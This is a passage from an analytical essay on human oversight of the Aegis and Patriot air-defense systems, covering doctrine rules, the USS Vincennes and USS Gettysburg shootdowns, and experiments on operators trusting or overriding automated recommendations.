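
Writing rules in advance gives the board time to debate a speed limit, consult intelligence reports and consider what a friendly jet would do, none of which is possible in 10 seconds. The board can also test the rule, and the people who approve it are more senior than those likely to be at the consoles on a night watch. According to Scharre, Aegis statements reflect what the ship's captain wants, while Patriot's automatic rules in 2003 reflected what its designers and testers had wanted years before.

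In *Hands on the Trigger* (2026), the AI policy group Americans for Responsible Innovation is less hopeful about what operators can contribute. It argues that brittleness and opacity are design problems, and that once a system is in service "the conditions for meaningful oversight are largely fixed". The group names Aegis among its examples of weapons with autonomous functions, and wants certification before the Pentagon awards a contract.

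Aegis is a partial exception, since its crews keep adjusting the rules after the ship enters service. But they can only write rules about properties that the software measures, and they rely on its tracks being right. A speed or altitude limit doesn't help if the computer has assigned the wrong speed or altitude to a contact. The group's argument therefore still applies to the software that measures and tracks contacts.

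Pentagon policy does not require the captain's caution either. Horowitz (2025) points out in *Autonomous Weapon Systems* that Directive 3000.09 does not require a human in the loop, although officials often cite such a requirement. The tight control that Scharre saw comes from the Navy's own orders and habits.

It is harder to judge how consistently ships follow these rules. Scharre relied on a four-hour interview and a demonstration at a training center, which are good evidence of what the Navy teaches. Hawley, who has no stake in the Navy's reputation, told him that Aegis crews get regular feedback because they use the system every day at sea, and that Navy leaders were "absolutely paranoid" about repeating USS *Vincennes*'s mistaken shootdown of an airliner. Scharre observed that nothing similar had happened in nearly 30 years, but he wrote before USS *Gettysburg* shot down a Navy jet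 in 2024. People ordered the shots in both shootdowns.

### Rules that overlap or go out of date

Statements that are sensible alone may still cause trouble in combination. Suppose one statement applies Semi-Auto to unidentified aircraft, so that an operator must approve each shot, while the invented rule for fast, low contacts launches automatically. An unidentified jet flying fast and low from the east meets both. If the more automatic action prevails, the system fires on the jet without an operator's approval. The crew would also have to remember that switching off one launching rule does not exempt a contact that another one covers.

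One statement could also trigger another. If one labeled certain tracks hostile and another fired at hostile tracks, together they would launch at contacts that neither would have fired at alone. The sailor who wrote the labeling statement might have thought it only classified tracks.

A ship with 10 statements that it can switch on separately has 2¹⁰, or 1,024, possible sets of active rules, and no crew can test them all. Fixed packages are a good answer because a crew that uses only three of them, one at a time, has just three sets to test. But Galluch said that crews can also activate statements individually, and a captain who adds one rule to a tested package during an attack creates a set that may never have been tested.

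The other problem is that the situation can change while the statement stays the same. In the example, the rule covers bearings from 040 to 100 degrees because the hostile coast lies to the east. If the ship sails around a headland and the coast is now to the north, the rule covers the wrong bearings. If an aircraft carrier moves its return route into the rule's sector, the rule covers the carrier's returning pilots.

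Aegis software also changes. Filipoff, in *How the Fleet Forgot to Fight, Pt. 4*, writes that frequent updates to combat systems make it hard for sailors to keep their skills current, and that scripted training can hide the decline. The Pentagon's test office listed five planned deliveries for one generation of Aegis software in its fiscal year 2024 report and six in its fiscal year 2025 report. An update that changes how the system estimates a contact's altitude may change which aircraft a rule covers, so crews have reason to repeat their tests after each update.

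These are weaknesses in principle, and no published accident report attributes a wrongful launch to an outdated or overlapping Aegis statement. An expiry time on each statement, or a review whenever the ship changes area, can partly address these weaknesses.

### Mode confusion when the mode is a list

Aegis can be on automatic for some contacts and not for others, whereas a Phalanx gun is either on automatic or not.

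A crew can get that wrong in ordinary ways. An officer coming on watch may hear that the ship is in Semi-Auto but not that one Auto-Special statement is still active for the eastern sector. The officer may know about the statement but remember its range limit as 15 km instead of 25 km, and so expect the system to fire about 43 seconds later than it will at a jet approaching at 230 metres per second. Or the crew may know every limit but fail to notice that a contact is about to cross one.

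Besides the rules, some older ships had another setting that a crew could be wrong about. Rich Calabrese, a director at Lockheed Martin, which builds Aegis, said in The War Zone's *Everything You Ever Wanted To Know About The Navy's Ever-Evolving Aegis Combat* that ships once switched between separate computer programs for ballistic missile defense and for defense against aircraft. A later version, Baseline 9, combined the two, so a crew no longer has to choose which kind of threat the ship is set up to fight.

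A list of active statements would help with the watch change but not with the approaching jet. Ten statements with six conditions each contain 60 values, too many to compare with a moving contact in a few seconds. As with Patriot's launcher status, the display would have to show what the system will do, by marking every contact it will fire at and every contact about to qualify. The key's light is the clearest indication in public accounts, but it shows only that the weapons are live, not what would make them fire.

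Calabrese, who speaks for the manufacturer, said that newer software gives operators probabilities or the reasons behind the system's decisions, so that they can judge whether to veto a shot. That would help with the contact on the screen, but he also said that "there's really no time for the operator to be in the loop", which limits how much operators will read. An explanation would be most useful in the two minutes before the jet reaches the line.

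*Aegis Modernization Program*, in the *FY 2025 Annual Report* (2026) of the test office DOT&E, records continuing problems with hardware reliability and software stability in the Aegis Display System, which presents information to the crew, and in the older SPY-1 radar. DOT&E had reported the same problems a year earlier. It judged one recent software version, Capability Package 22-1, not operationally suitable because of low reliability and availability. Tracking exercises by the cruiser USS *Chosin* in March 2025 also revealed performance problems in Aegis and in the network ships use to share radar data.

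In manual mode, an unstable display would be a nuisance, because the crew could see that it had stopped working and hold fire. With an Auto-Special statement active and the key at green, the crew could lose its view of the rules while they still applied. DOT&E does not report that this has happened, and the published findings do not cover whether the screens show which statements are active.

The answer may be in classified reports. DOT&E expects to complete one on the current generation of software after tests in fiscal year 2027, and another on the version for the newest destroyers after fiscal year 2028. An attempt to gather data on that newer version in a March 2024 flight test largely failed because of problems with the radar and the weapon system. Testers could check the crew's understanding without a live missile by freezing a simulated battle halfway through a watch and asking the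 tactical action officer which contacts the system would fire at if the key went to green.

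## Two Aegis shootdowns ordered by people: USS Vincennes (1988) and USS Gettysburg (2024)

Unless a doctrine statement is set to launch by itself, an Aegis ship fires only when a person decides to. On two Aegis cruisers, a person decided to fire at aircraft that were no threat. In 1988 the captain of USS *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner, killing all 290 people aboard. In 2024 USS *Gettysburg* fired on two US Navy F/A-18s returning to their carrier and destroyed one, whose crew of two ejected and survived.

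### Seven minutes over the Strait of Hormuz

On the morning of 3 July 1988, the *Vincennes* and the frigate USS *Elmer Montgomery* were fighting Iranian gunboats in the strait. At 06:47 GMT, four minutes after the cruiser opened fire, Iran Air Flight 655 took off from Bandar Abbas, an airfield used by both airlines and Iran's air force. The Airbus A300 was on a scheduled flight to Dubai, 27 minutes late, and its airway passed almost directly over the cruiser. Two missiles hit it at 13,500 feet, eight nautical miles from the cruiser and about seven minutes after the cruiser's radar first detected it.

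The crew of USS *Vincennes* had reasons to expect an attack. Iran had recently moved F-14 fighters to Bandar Abbas, and intelligence officers had warned of trouble around the 4 July holiday. After the attack on USS *Stark* the year before, the Navy had told captains in the Gulf that they did not have to wait to be shot at before firing.

Rear Admiral William Fogarty led the inquiry, published as the U.S. Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988). He had much better evidence than the board that examined Nathan White's death in 2003, because the ship's tapes recorded the Aegis computers' data second by second, along with most operators' button presses. The table compares those recordings with what people in the combat information center reported at the time or remembered afterward.

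| Time (GMT) | What the Aegis computers recorded | What the crew reported or remembered |
|---|---|---|
| 06:47 | New track 47 nautical miles away, answering IFF on Mode 3, code 6760 | Some hear talk of a possible F-4 or F-14 |
| 06:50 | 34 miles, 6,160 feet, still only Mode 3 | A Mode 2 reply and a "possible F-14" |
| 06:51 | 29 miles, 7,000 feet | An Iranian F-14 heading for the ship |
| 06:52 | 20 miles, 10,000 feet | One operator remembers the altitude starting to fall |
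| 06:53 | 14 miles, 12,000 feet | Repeated reports of falling altitude |
| 06:54 | 10 miles, 12,950 feet, 385 knots at launch | Several remember about 7,800 feet, some of them at about 445 knots |

The recordings do not show what the captain, his air defense adviser and the tactical action officer had on their own consoles. The recordings therefore establish what those three could have called up, but not for certain what they saw. The large screens at the front of the room showed each track's position, course and label, but could not show altitude in real time.

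### How an airliner became an F-14

Civilian airliners use IFF Mode 3, though military aircraft can use it too. Mode 2 is military, and the ship's intelligence linked Mode 2 code 1100 to Iranian F-14s. Flight 655 never sent a Mode 2 reply, and Airbus had never delivered an aircraft equipped to send one.

The reply did, however, appear on the identification supervisor's separate IFF display, which accepted replies only from a chosen distance. He selected the new track as it left Bandar Abbas and kept it selected for almost 90 seconds. He may have assumed that the display was following the aircraft, but the distance setting stayed near the airfield while the Airbus flew about six miles closer to the ship. Fogarty concluded that a military aircraft on the ground had probably answered the query. Weather conditions that day bent radio signals along the surface of the sea, so that aircraft's reply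 could travel unusually far.

The equipment had worked as designed. The supervisor's error resembles mode confusion because he was apparently wrong about what a setting would do, but the setting was on an IFF display and did not affect who could launch a missile. Two displays gave different readings for the same aircraft, and the supervisor announced the more alarming one over the internal voice circuit.

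Another operator then labeled the track "F-14" on the large screen, so the whole room saw one person's conclusion from a momentary reading displayed alongside the radar's measurements. When an officer stood up and said "possible COMAIR", Navy shorthand for a commercial aircraft, the captain, Will Rogers, acknowledged him by raising a hand.

About 18 miles away, sailors on the frigate USS *Sides* were watching the same aircraft. They read a Mode 3 code close to the correct one, saw the aircraft climbing and judged that it was an airliner carrying pilgrims. One of them remembered that he and a shipmate had told their tactical action officer, but the officer did not recall this. The *Sides*'s captain also decided that the aircraft was no threat and turned his attention elsewhere. This was an easier decision for him because the aircraft was not flying toward his ship. The released timeline contains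 no message in which the *Sides* questioned the F-14 label, although the frigate had come under the *Vincennes*'s command three minutes before the launch.

### The descent that the tapes do not show

The captain's air defense adviser relied mainly on the tactical information coordinator, a sailor who passed track data over the voice circuit. When the aircraft was about 15 miles away, the coordinator began reporting that it was losing altitude. He repeated this at what he called "every open shot" on the circuit so that the officers would not forget it, and by the end he was reportedly yelling.

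General George Crist, who headed US Central Command, described the reported dive as 1,000 feet per mile. At that rate, the aircraft would have dropped from 11,000 feet at 15 miles to 6,000 feet at 10 miles. The tapes show it at 12,950 feet at that range and still climbing.

The ship's own radio warnings to the aircraft contradicted the reports of a dive. In them, sailors gave the aircraft's altitude as 4,000 feet at 06:49, 7,000 feet at 06:51, and 9,000 and then 10,000 feet at 06:52. Most reports of a descent came after these warnings, but anyone who had followed both would have had reason to ask what had changed.

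One of the two kinds of explanation Fogarty considered was a mix-up between range and altitude. The coordinator said he had called out figures once a mile toward the end. A listener who heard "eleven, ten, nine" and took them for thousands of feet would have imagined a dive of exactly 1,000 feet per mile. Fogarty did not make that calculation, and the match may be a coincidence, but it favors the mix-up over pure invention.

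A Navy psychiatrist and a physiologist offered the other explanation, which they called "scenario fulfillment". A person who is sure that an F-14 is attacking may unconsciously distort new information to fit that belief. The two explanations are compatible, since someone who expects a dive is more likely to hear one in an ambiguous string of numbers.

Crew members' mistaken memories made the record less accurate. Fogarty traced one supervisor's recollection of 7,800 feet to the altitude of the wreckage 33 seconds after the missile hit. Another operator testified that he could not get the same figure out of his mind. Nine and a half hours after the launch, the Navy was still reporting up the chain of command that the aircraft had been at 7,800 feet and descending. Early public statements repeated the crew's version. The Los Angeles Times article *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found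 Critically Inaccurate* reported that Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, had at first described a plane diving at more than 500 miles an hour outside its air corridor.

A change of track number may have added to the confusion. The *Vincennes* first reported the Airbus as track 4474, but the Airbus's number then changed to 4131. At 06:52 an operator called up 4474 again for five seconds, but by then it belonged to a different aircraft 110 miles away, flying at 11,900 feet and 448 knots. Fogarty found that two aircraft had never shared the number 4131 on the data link, but he did not discuss whether anyone else had looked up the old number. The other aircraft's speed was close to the 445 knots that some of the crew remembered, while the Airbus was flying at 383. But the other aircraft's altitude does not fit the remembered dive, so the old number could at most explain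 the wrong speed.

### Several approvals and one source

Several people had to agree before the *Vincennes* fired. The captain's adviser told the task force headquarters in Bahrain that the ship intended to engage an F-14 at 20 miles unless it turned away. Rear Admiral Anthony Less, who commanded the task force, agreed but ordered the ship to warn the aircraft first. Rogers held fire at 20 miles because the ship had detected no radar signals from the aircraft, and he waited until it was about 10 miles away before deciding. A missile supervisor confirmed the order with the officer in charge of the air defense consoles and pressed the switch that authorized firing, and Rogers turned the firing key.

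These steps delayed the shot and gave the crew time to reconsider, but none of them brought in new evidence about what the aircraft was. Less had no usable live data link, so he could not check the ship's reports. Rogers was watching the gunboats, which he considered the more immediate danger. One of his two main guns had jammed, and the ship was turning so sharply to aim the other that books and equipment fell to the floor. He did not normally read altitudes from his own console because he thought his operators read theirs better.

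His adviser, an experienced officer, had a console that would have shown the climb at a glance, but he testified that he had "no reason to doubt" the sailors reporting a dive. The officer whose normal job included checking their reports was new to the position and had not finished qualifying for it. The crew had also reorganized the watch for the Gulf, which left him acting largely as another console operator.

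People took the aircraft's silence as stronger evidence of hostility than it was. The *Vincennes* and the *Sides* broadcast repeated warnings on two emergency frequencies, one military and one civilian. An airliner could not be expected to hear the military frequency, and Fogarty thought the pilot was probably too busy after takeoff to monitor the civilian one. The warnings also did not make clear which aircraft they were meant for. In the previous month, US ships in the Gulf had issued 150 challenges, 125 of them to Iranian military aircraft and only two to airliners. A crew with that experience might well assume that any aircraft worth challenging was military, and have little practice in recognizing an airliner that did not reply.

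The senior officers who reviewed the case disagreed about how much the errors mattered. Fogarty wrote that if Rogers had relied only on the data in the Aegis computers, he "might not have engaged". Crist thought that the last report of a dive "may have been pivotal". Crowe doubted that altitude alone would have been decisive, since an aircraft at 13,000 feet could still have attacked and Rogers would have had to treat an unidentified contact as hostile anyway.

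Crowe was right that no single correction would have proved the aircraft harmless, but he weighed the errors mostly one at a time. Without the errors, Rogers would have had a contact on an airway, answering a civilian code, emitting no fighter radar and climbing steadily. Together, those facts are far stronger evidence of an airliner than any one of them alone. Fogarty called altitude one of the most useful signs that an aircraft means no harm.

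### Would an automatic rule have fired?

The crew, not Aegis, misidentified the aircraft as a fighter. The computers measured the aircraft's track correctly, and Crowe pointed out that nobody had ever advertised the system as able to tell one type of aircraft from another.

An automatic rule based only on measured speed and altitude might have spared the airliner. The hypothetical rule in the previous section covered contacts flying faster than 200 metres per second and lower than 100 metres, but the Airbus was flying at about 197 metres per second and nearly 4,000 metres up. A rule that fired at any track labeled hostile would have done no better than the crew, because the crew had supplied the label. The advantage would have come from the measurements, which the crew could also have used.

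Nobody outside the Navy can compare this with the rules that were active. Fogarty's team examined which doctrine statements the crew had entered and switched on, but the released copy of the report has nothing under the heading "Combat Systems Doctrine". Still, the sequence of orders, the authorizing switch and the key leave little doubt that people launched the missiles. The only automatic setting the Navy released is for the ship's two Phalanx guns. One was out of order, and the other was in automatic mode with "hold fire" on.

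Fogarty recommended an option to show altitude on the large screens and a way to make the IFF distance setting follow the selected track. He also wanted missile exercises in which some of the targets imitated airliners. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Iran Airbus Crash Tied to U.S. Errors*, Defense Secretary Frank Carlucci announced changes to the displays and psychological testing for Aegis operators. Crist had given the air defense adviser a letter of censure for passing on inaccurate information, but Carlucci had it withdrawn, and nobody was disciplined.

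### Two missiles in the Red Sea

In December 2024 the *Gettysburg* was in charge of air defense for the aircraft carrier USS *Harry S. Truman*'s strike group. The group had just attacked targets in Yemen belonging to the Houthis, an armed movement that had been firing on ships in the Red Sea. The Houthis answered with drones and anti-ship cruise missiles sooner than the Americans had expected.

Between 23:25 and 23:26 GMT on 21 December, early on 22 December local time, the *Gettysburg* fired two SM-2 missiles at two F/A-18s, and its crew also targeted a third, according to Air Force Times. The first jet had been refueling other aircraft and was approaching the carrier to land. Its crew saw the missile rise, assumed it was meant for a drone, then watched it turn toward them and ejected. The second jet's pilot switched on the afterburners, and the missile passed one or two aircraft lengths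 behind the jet and fell into the sea.

On the *Gettysburg*, the crew had identified the first jet as a Houthi cruise missile, according to The War Zone's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet*. The reasons go back several weeks. The ship had spent only seven of the previous 45 days operating with the strike group and had returned to the Red Sea three days earlier. It took no part in planning the strikes. Its captain, Justin Hodges, told investigators he was surprised when commanders redirected jets returning from the strikes to hunt drones and missiles, and he called his superiors to object. As the jets came back to the carrier, observers on the cruiser believed all friendly aircraft had already landed.

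The systems that might have corrected that belief had been unreliable. The ship had reduced its main radar's coverage so that its helicopter could land, and restored full coverage only shortly before the engagement. A radar aircraft overhead was having trouble with its radar. The Link 16 data network, which aircraft and ships use to share their positions, had been down for about three hours earlier in the evening.

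The IFF system was the most serious problem. Sailors described intermittent faults in which old replies stayed on the screen, replies in the military Mode 5 did not appear, and IFF data failed to match tracks from the network through which ships share radar data. The strike group had left these faults essentially unaddressed for weeks. The Washington Times (2025) reports that the watch in the combat information center changed while the jets were returning, and that the incoming operators did not know about the IFF malfunction. The returning jets appeared to them as unknown contacts. The investigators gave the cause as "Expectation and false belief" that Link 16 and IFF were working.

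### Five minutes without a cease-fire

At 23:25 a lawyer on the strike group's staff noticed friendly symbols where the display had shown an enemy cruise missile. Then someone called over a voice circuit, "Stop shooting at us." The battle watch captain, the officer then overseeing the fight, gave no order to cease fire, hold fire or break off the engagement for almost five minutes. *Air Force Times* mentions this officer in describing the strike group's staff, who may not have been aboard the cruiser.

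A faster order would probably not have saved the first jet, since the *Gettysburg* launched both missiles within about a minute. But the second jet escaped by only a few aircraft lengths, and the crew had targeted a third and could still have fired again during those five minutes. *The War Zone* reports that some calls to cease fire were unheard or ignored.

The rule that a person must approve each launch does not cover the separate decision to stop a missile after launch. Aegis crews can destroy their own missiles in flight, as Scharre saw at the training center. But someone has to believe the warning in time, and at that moment people were still working out whether a friendly aircraft had been hit.

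### What the investigators said about the captain

The Navy released the investigation on 4 December 2025. Rear Admiral Kavon Hakimzadeh, who oversaw it, concluded that Hodges had "low situational awareness" and that his team could not help him regain it. The investigators found that his decision was wrong given the "totality of information" available.

Press reports quote the investigators' verdict on the decision to engage differently. *The War Zone* has "neither responsible nor prudent", while Breaking Defense's *Navy blames crew, training for losing F-18s, other mishaps from Truman CSG* (2025) and Task & Purpose have "neither reasonable nor prudent". The second wording is more likely to be correct because two outlets use it and it is a common legal phrase, though the meaning is nearly the same. The outlets agree that the investigators also said action "at multiple levels" could have prevented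 the shootdown.

Fogarty found that Rogers had acted prudently, given what his crew told him and the time he had. Hakimzadeh's team also considered information that was available but had not reached Gettysburg's captain or had not persuaded him. Rogers would have fared worse by that standard, since the correct altitude was available on consoles in the same room. The stricter standard gives captains good reason to build teams that check their reports, but it also makes it easier to blame someone for missing a clue that is obvious only in hindsight.

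The Navy's published account does not establish which Aegis settings were active. *Breaking Defense* calls the *Gettysburg* report the most heavily redacted of the four that the Navy released that day, and none of the press accounts identifies the doctrine statements in force or says whether the Navy redacted them. The press accounts consistently describe the captain deciding to engage. That fits a semi-automatic or manual setting, but he could also have activated an automatic rule or allowed one to run.

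Hodges left the ship about a month after the shootdown. *The War Zone* reports that the Navy relieved him, while *The Washington Times* describes his departure as the end of a standard two-year tour. The Navy says it took action against those involved but will not say what action. Vice Admiral George Wikoff, the fleet commander, wrote that he had failed to assess the total risk from poor equipment and the group's limited practice together.

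### Broken equipment and a misread mode

A crew that misreads its system's mode and a crew that trusts a broken sensor can look alike, since both act confidently on a false idea of what the system is doing. But the two errors need different prevention. A console can show the mode because someone selected it, whereas the *Gettysburg*'s IFF problem was an intermittent fault, not a setting. A clearer display of the engagement mode would not have helped the ship's watch, who may have known exactly which settings were active.

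A broken IFF system is especially deceptive because its failure looks like information about the contact. A missing reply is a reason for suspicion only if the system is working, but the screen looks the same either way.

An invented example shows how much this changes. Suppose there are ten friendly jets for every missile among contacts like these, missiles never answer, and 2 percent of friendly jets fail to answer even when the ship's equipment works.

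| State of the ship's IFF | Friendly jets that appear silent | Chance that a silent contact is a missile |
|---|---|---|
| Working | 2% | 83% |
| Losing half of all replies | 51% | 16% |
| Dead | 100% | 9% |

An operator who believes the equipment is working will think the contact is probably a missile. If the equipment is dead, the contact's silence is not evidence, and the odds are still ten to one that the contact is friendly. The operator could reason perfectly and still approve firing on a probable friendly, because the track does not show that the ship's equipment has failed.

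Fogarty found that Aegis performed excellently on the *Vincennes*, and the crew went wrong by believing one another over the data. On the *Gettysburg*, investigators criticized people throughout the chain of command for relying too much on the ship's technology. Telling sailors to trust the system more would have helped on the *Vincennes* but done harm on the *Gettysburg*. Sailors need to know how far to trust each part of the system at a given time.

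The two kinds of error can also combine. According to the 1987 manual, Patriot's computer skipped its final IFF check before a launch if the IFF equipment was not working. The fault therefore changed what the mode did without anyone touching a switch. A crew that knew it was in semi-automatic mode, but did not know about the fault, would have expected a check that the computer would not make.

A crew can check whether its IFF system has failed completely by querying an aircraft it knows is friendly, such as its own helicopter. Intermittent faults are harder to catch. If the equipment loses half of all replies, a single query will miss the fault half the time. Four queries will all succeed only about 6 percent of the time, so a short series of tests at each change of watch would expose most faults that severe, provided that the outgoing watch also passes on what it has learned.

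### The Navy's repairs and retraining

The summary in U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025) attributes the shootdown to too little training together, a lack of cohesion across the strike group, and a lack of "forceful backup" (the Navy's term for speaking up when a shipmate is making a mistake) on the cruiser. It does not mention the IFF or data link faults, so a reader who saw only this summary would think the crew had failed with working equipment.

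Navy officials were more open with reporters. They said that the IFF fault affected ships across the fleet, and that the Navy had spent more than $55 million since the shootdown correcting faults in Aegis. More than 30 of its warships had fought in the region, and the fighting had exposed software problems. The organization that trains surface ships for combat has started 15 new training initiatives. Hakimzadeh recommended sending the report to dozens of units so that they could change their procedures.

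The software repairs address the cause most directly, since the jets' replies can help only if the ship receives them and attaches them to the right tracks. But a repaired system can fail again, and the published accounts do not describe any new indication to warn the watch team when IFF stops working. Testers found the problems aboard USS *Chosin* three months after the shootdown, though later repairs may have fixed them.

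Training people to speak up is hard to get right. On the *Vincennes*, the sailor who spoke up most forcefully was reporting a dive that was not happening, while the captain responded to the officer who suggested a commercial aircraft by raising his hand. Backup works better when the person offering it has checked something the captain has not seen, such as the altitude on the console, because repeating a report more loudly only adds pressure.

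The Navy has also set up an Office of Warfighting Advantage to incorporate the lessons of such accidents into training. A senior official told reporters that he could not say "with full confidence that we've addressed every single thing that can happen."

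## Experiments on operators who approve or override a machine's choice

The official reports on the *Vincennes* and the *Gettysburg* cannot show what the same crews would have done with a different display or setting. Experiments can partly answer this, because researchers can show many people the same aircraft and change only what the computer does or when a piece of evidence appears. But the experiments are less realistic. Most participants have never worked at a military console, and a mistake costs them a few cents at most.

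### The same evidence in a different order

In the 1990s, Leonard Adelman of George Mason University ran experiments with Patriot officers, who were more realistic participants than most studies used, at the Army's simulators in Fort Bliss. *Examining the Effect of Information Sequence* (Adelman and Bresnick, 1995) reports that, under certain conditions, changing the order in which officers received the same information changed how they identified an aircraft and what they did about it.

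By the rules of probability it should not. Each clue multiplies the odds that an aircraft is hostile by some factor. Suppose that a missing IFF reply triples the odds and flying in a safe corridor cuts them to a third. An aircraft that starts at even odds is back at even odds after both clues, whichever came first:

1 × 3 × ⅓ = 1 × ⅓ × 3 = 1.

In his talk *Demonstrating the Effect of Context on the Information Processing*, Adelman argues that experienced officers, alone or in two-person teams, reinterpret a clue in light of what they already know. They keep their earlier impression if they can explain the latest clue away, and otherwise they go with the latest clue. An officer who has already seen an aircraft in a safe corridor may blame a missing IFF reply on a broken transponder, while one who learns of the missing reply first may suspect that an enemy pilot has found the corridor. On the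 *Vincennes*, anyone who had already heard "F-14" could explain away the civilian IFF code, because military aircraft can send it too.

The computer's label usually appears on a Patriot console before the crew has worked out anything for itself, so an operator in semi-automatic mode may judge the other evidence in light of that label before approving a shot. In automatic mode the computer decides. Its identification scoring adds and subtracts points, so the order of the evidence doesn't change the total. In this respect the computer is more consistent than a person, but it can make the same error repeatedly.

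The officers may have been acting rationally, because the order of events can itself be evidence. A jet that leaves a safe corridor near an airfield is more worrying than one that joins it. The experiments show that sequence can change the decisions of trained people, but not how often it does so in combat.

### Overriding the computer or taking only the hard cases

The closest comparison of approval and veto in air defense is *Human and Computer Task Allocation in Air Defense Systems* (Chinnis, Cohen and Bresnick, 1985), done for the Army when Patriot was new. Hawley was one of the report's technical reviewers. People who worked with Patriot had already told the researchers that operators grew bored in the fully automatic mode and lacked confidence in it.

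The 24 participants, recruited from schools and universities in northern Virginia, sat at a simulated radar screen for three two-hour sessions. Each aircraft took about a minute to reach the line where missiles launched. The computer judged each aircraft by four clues, such as its altitude and IFF reply, each of which was right 60 percent of the time. A fifth clue, the side of the screen the aircraft came from, was right 76 percent of the time. The computer did not use this clue, which represented information a crew may have that its computer lacks. Participants had to discover the clue's value for themselves.

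Chinnis and colleagues concentrated on the third of the aircraft that were doubtful because the computer's clues were split two against two. The best response in these cases was to follow the fifth clue, and the table shows how often participants did.

| Arrangement | If the participant did nothing | Nearest engagement mode | Six aircraft on screen | Fifteen aircraft on screen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
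| Manual | No shot | Manual | 74.6% | 61.3% |
| Override | The computer destroyed whatever it had labeled hostile | Automatic | 71.7% | 64.5% |
| Screening | The computer settled the clear cases and left doubtful ones alone | Automatic for clear cases, manual for doubtful ones | 72.2% | 70.9% |
| Computer alone | Not applicable | Automatic with nobody at the console | 50% | 50% |

With six aircraft on the screen, the three arrangements that included a person did about equally well. With fifteen aircraft and a new one every four seconds, performance got worse under manual and override but held steady under screening. At this higher load, screening clearly beat manual (*p* = 0.005) and probably beat override (*p* = 0.07). The gap between manual and override could easily be due to chance (*p* = 0.28), so the experiment doesn't show whether approval or veto works better. None of the arrangements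 quite reproduced semi-automatic mode, because the computer never recommended a shot and waited for approval.

The gain from screening was also smaller in aircraft than in percentages of best responses. Following the fifth clue gave the right identification 76 percent of the time and ignoring it 24 percent, so the expected share of correct identifications is

0.24 + 0.52 × (share of best responses).

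At the higher load, participants would get about 56 of 100 doubtful aircraft right in manual mode, 58 with override and 61 with screening. The computer alone would get 50, and someone who used the fifth clue perfectly would get 76. Results differed more between people than between modes. Over all the sessions, the best participant followed the clue in 91 percent of doubtful cases and the weakest in 56 percent, which gives some support to Hawley's view that an operator's skill matters more than the switch settings.

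Screening is close to the division of work that Hawley found missing from Patriot. It depends on the computer correctly identifying doubtful cases. The Tornado's flight path met the criteria for an anti-radiation missile, so a screening computer might well have treated it as a clear case.

The 1985 design had the same problem. When the computer's clues split three to one, it identified the aircraft by itself. For about a fifth of all aircraft, the fifth clue contradicted such a decision, and in those cases the fifth clue was right 58 percent of the time. Participants could still reverse the computer's label, but the screen did not prompt them to check it.

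Adelman and colleagues found the same problem in a later experiment, reported in *Real-Time Expert System Interfaces, Cognitive Processes, and Task Performance*. An interface that steered operators toward the cases that most needed them worked as intended on those cases. On less critical cases that still needed a person, operators did better when they chose for themselves where to look. Letting operators generate rules improved performance with every interface, which is mildly encouraging for Aegis doctrine statements.

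Whenever the 1985 participants misjudged an aircraft, its symbol began to flash, a great help that crews lack. The computer alone would have labeled only about 65 percent of aircraft correctly, so everyone soon learned not to rely on it. Half of the aircraft were hostile, a far higher share than Patriot crews faced in 2003. An operator whose computer is nearly always right does not learn to distrust it, and probably vetoes its choices less often.

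### Cadets and the public with wrong advice

The more recent experiments are surveys, with many more people and a much simpler task. In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to decide from the shape of the wings and tail whether aircraft belonged to their own military or an enemy's. Participants had 10 or 7 seconds to identify each aircraft. An AI or a human analyst then offered an identification that was right or wrong at random, and participants could keep or change their original answer. The AI or analyst was described as either thoroughly tested or still in testing.

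In Horowitz and Kahn's survey, people changed their answers after 23 percent of the recommendations. When the advice came from an AI, the rate was about 20 percent among people who knew least about AI, 25 percent among those with a moderate background, and 16 percent among those with the most. They conclude that a little knowledge makes people overconfident in the machine and that more knowledge corrects this. If so, a short introduction to a new system could make crews more willing to approve its recommendations before they learn where it fails. But the survey compared different people at one time and did not follow anyone as they learned.

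Changing an answer is not in itself a sign of bias, because someone who is close to guessing loses little by taking advice. In practice rounds with no time limit, the average participant got 2.65 of five aircraft right, or 53 percent on a question with two possible answers. Participants who got every practice aircraft right changed their answers after 18 percent of the AI's recommendations, compared with more than 25 percent for those who got none right.

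In May 2025, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compares the cadets with 702 university-educated people aged 25 or under from the earlier survey on the easier rounds, where a careful participant could check the advice against the picture.

| | Cadets | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Share of all rounds with AI advice in which participants switched to a wrong answer | 3.9% | 9.0% |
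| Estimated chance of following the AI when it was wrong | 8.3% | 18.2% |
| Share of rounds counted as rejecting right advice | 44.4% | 45.1% |

The second row is more useful for judging a person who approves shots, because about half of the advice in the first row was right and could not have misled anyone. On either measure, the cadets followed wrong advice less than half as often. They had also done better in practice, getting 77 percent right against 52 percent, but the gap remained after Kahn and colleagues adjusted for practice scores, age, sex, and knowledge of and trust in AI.

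Kahn and colleagues suggest, but do not claim to have proved, that military education and instruction in AI explain the difference. The public answered in 2022, mostly or entirely before ChatGPT appeared, and the cadets answered three years later. The cadets were volunteers, 45 percent of those invited, and earned a small amount of course credit. They had no more combat experience than the lieutenant in the Tornado case. A Patriot crew's task is also harder than matching a wing to a picture.

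Cadets changed their answers nearly twice as often when the aid was described as extensively tested as when it was described as still in testing. Whether the aid was an AI or a person made little difference. Young, educated members of the public hardly reacted to the description of testing. If trained people do adjust their trust to what they know about a system's testing, knowing how often the label was wrong might have made the crew that shot down the Tornado slower to approve firing.

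The true rate of algorithm aversion, the tendency to reject good advice because it comes from a machine, is probably much lower than 44 percent. Kahn and colleagues use the last row of the table to measure it and conclude that it is far more common than automation bias, but the percentages in that row appear to count every easier round with AI advice. Cadets received such advice in 44 percent of their 2,360 rounds, and half of the rounds were easier ones, which gives about 519, almost exactly the 516 in the analysis. That total would include rounds in which the AI agreed with a correct answer the cadet had already given, and a cadet who kept that answer would not have rejected any advice.

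Their historical example of aversion is also doubtful. They write that Aegis correctly identified Iran Air Flight 655 as a civilian airliner and that the *Vincennes*'s crew rejected the identification. But Aegis could not identify aircraft types, and the crew disregarded its measurements instead.

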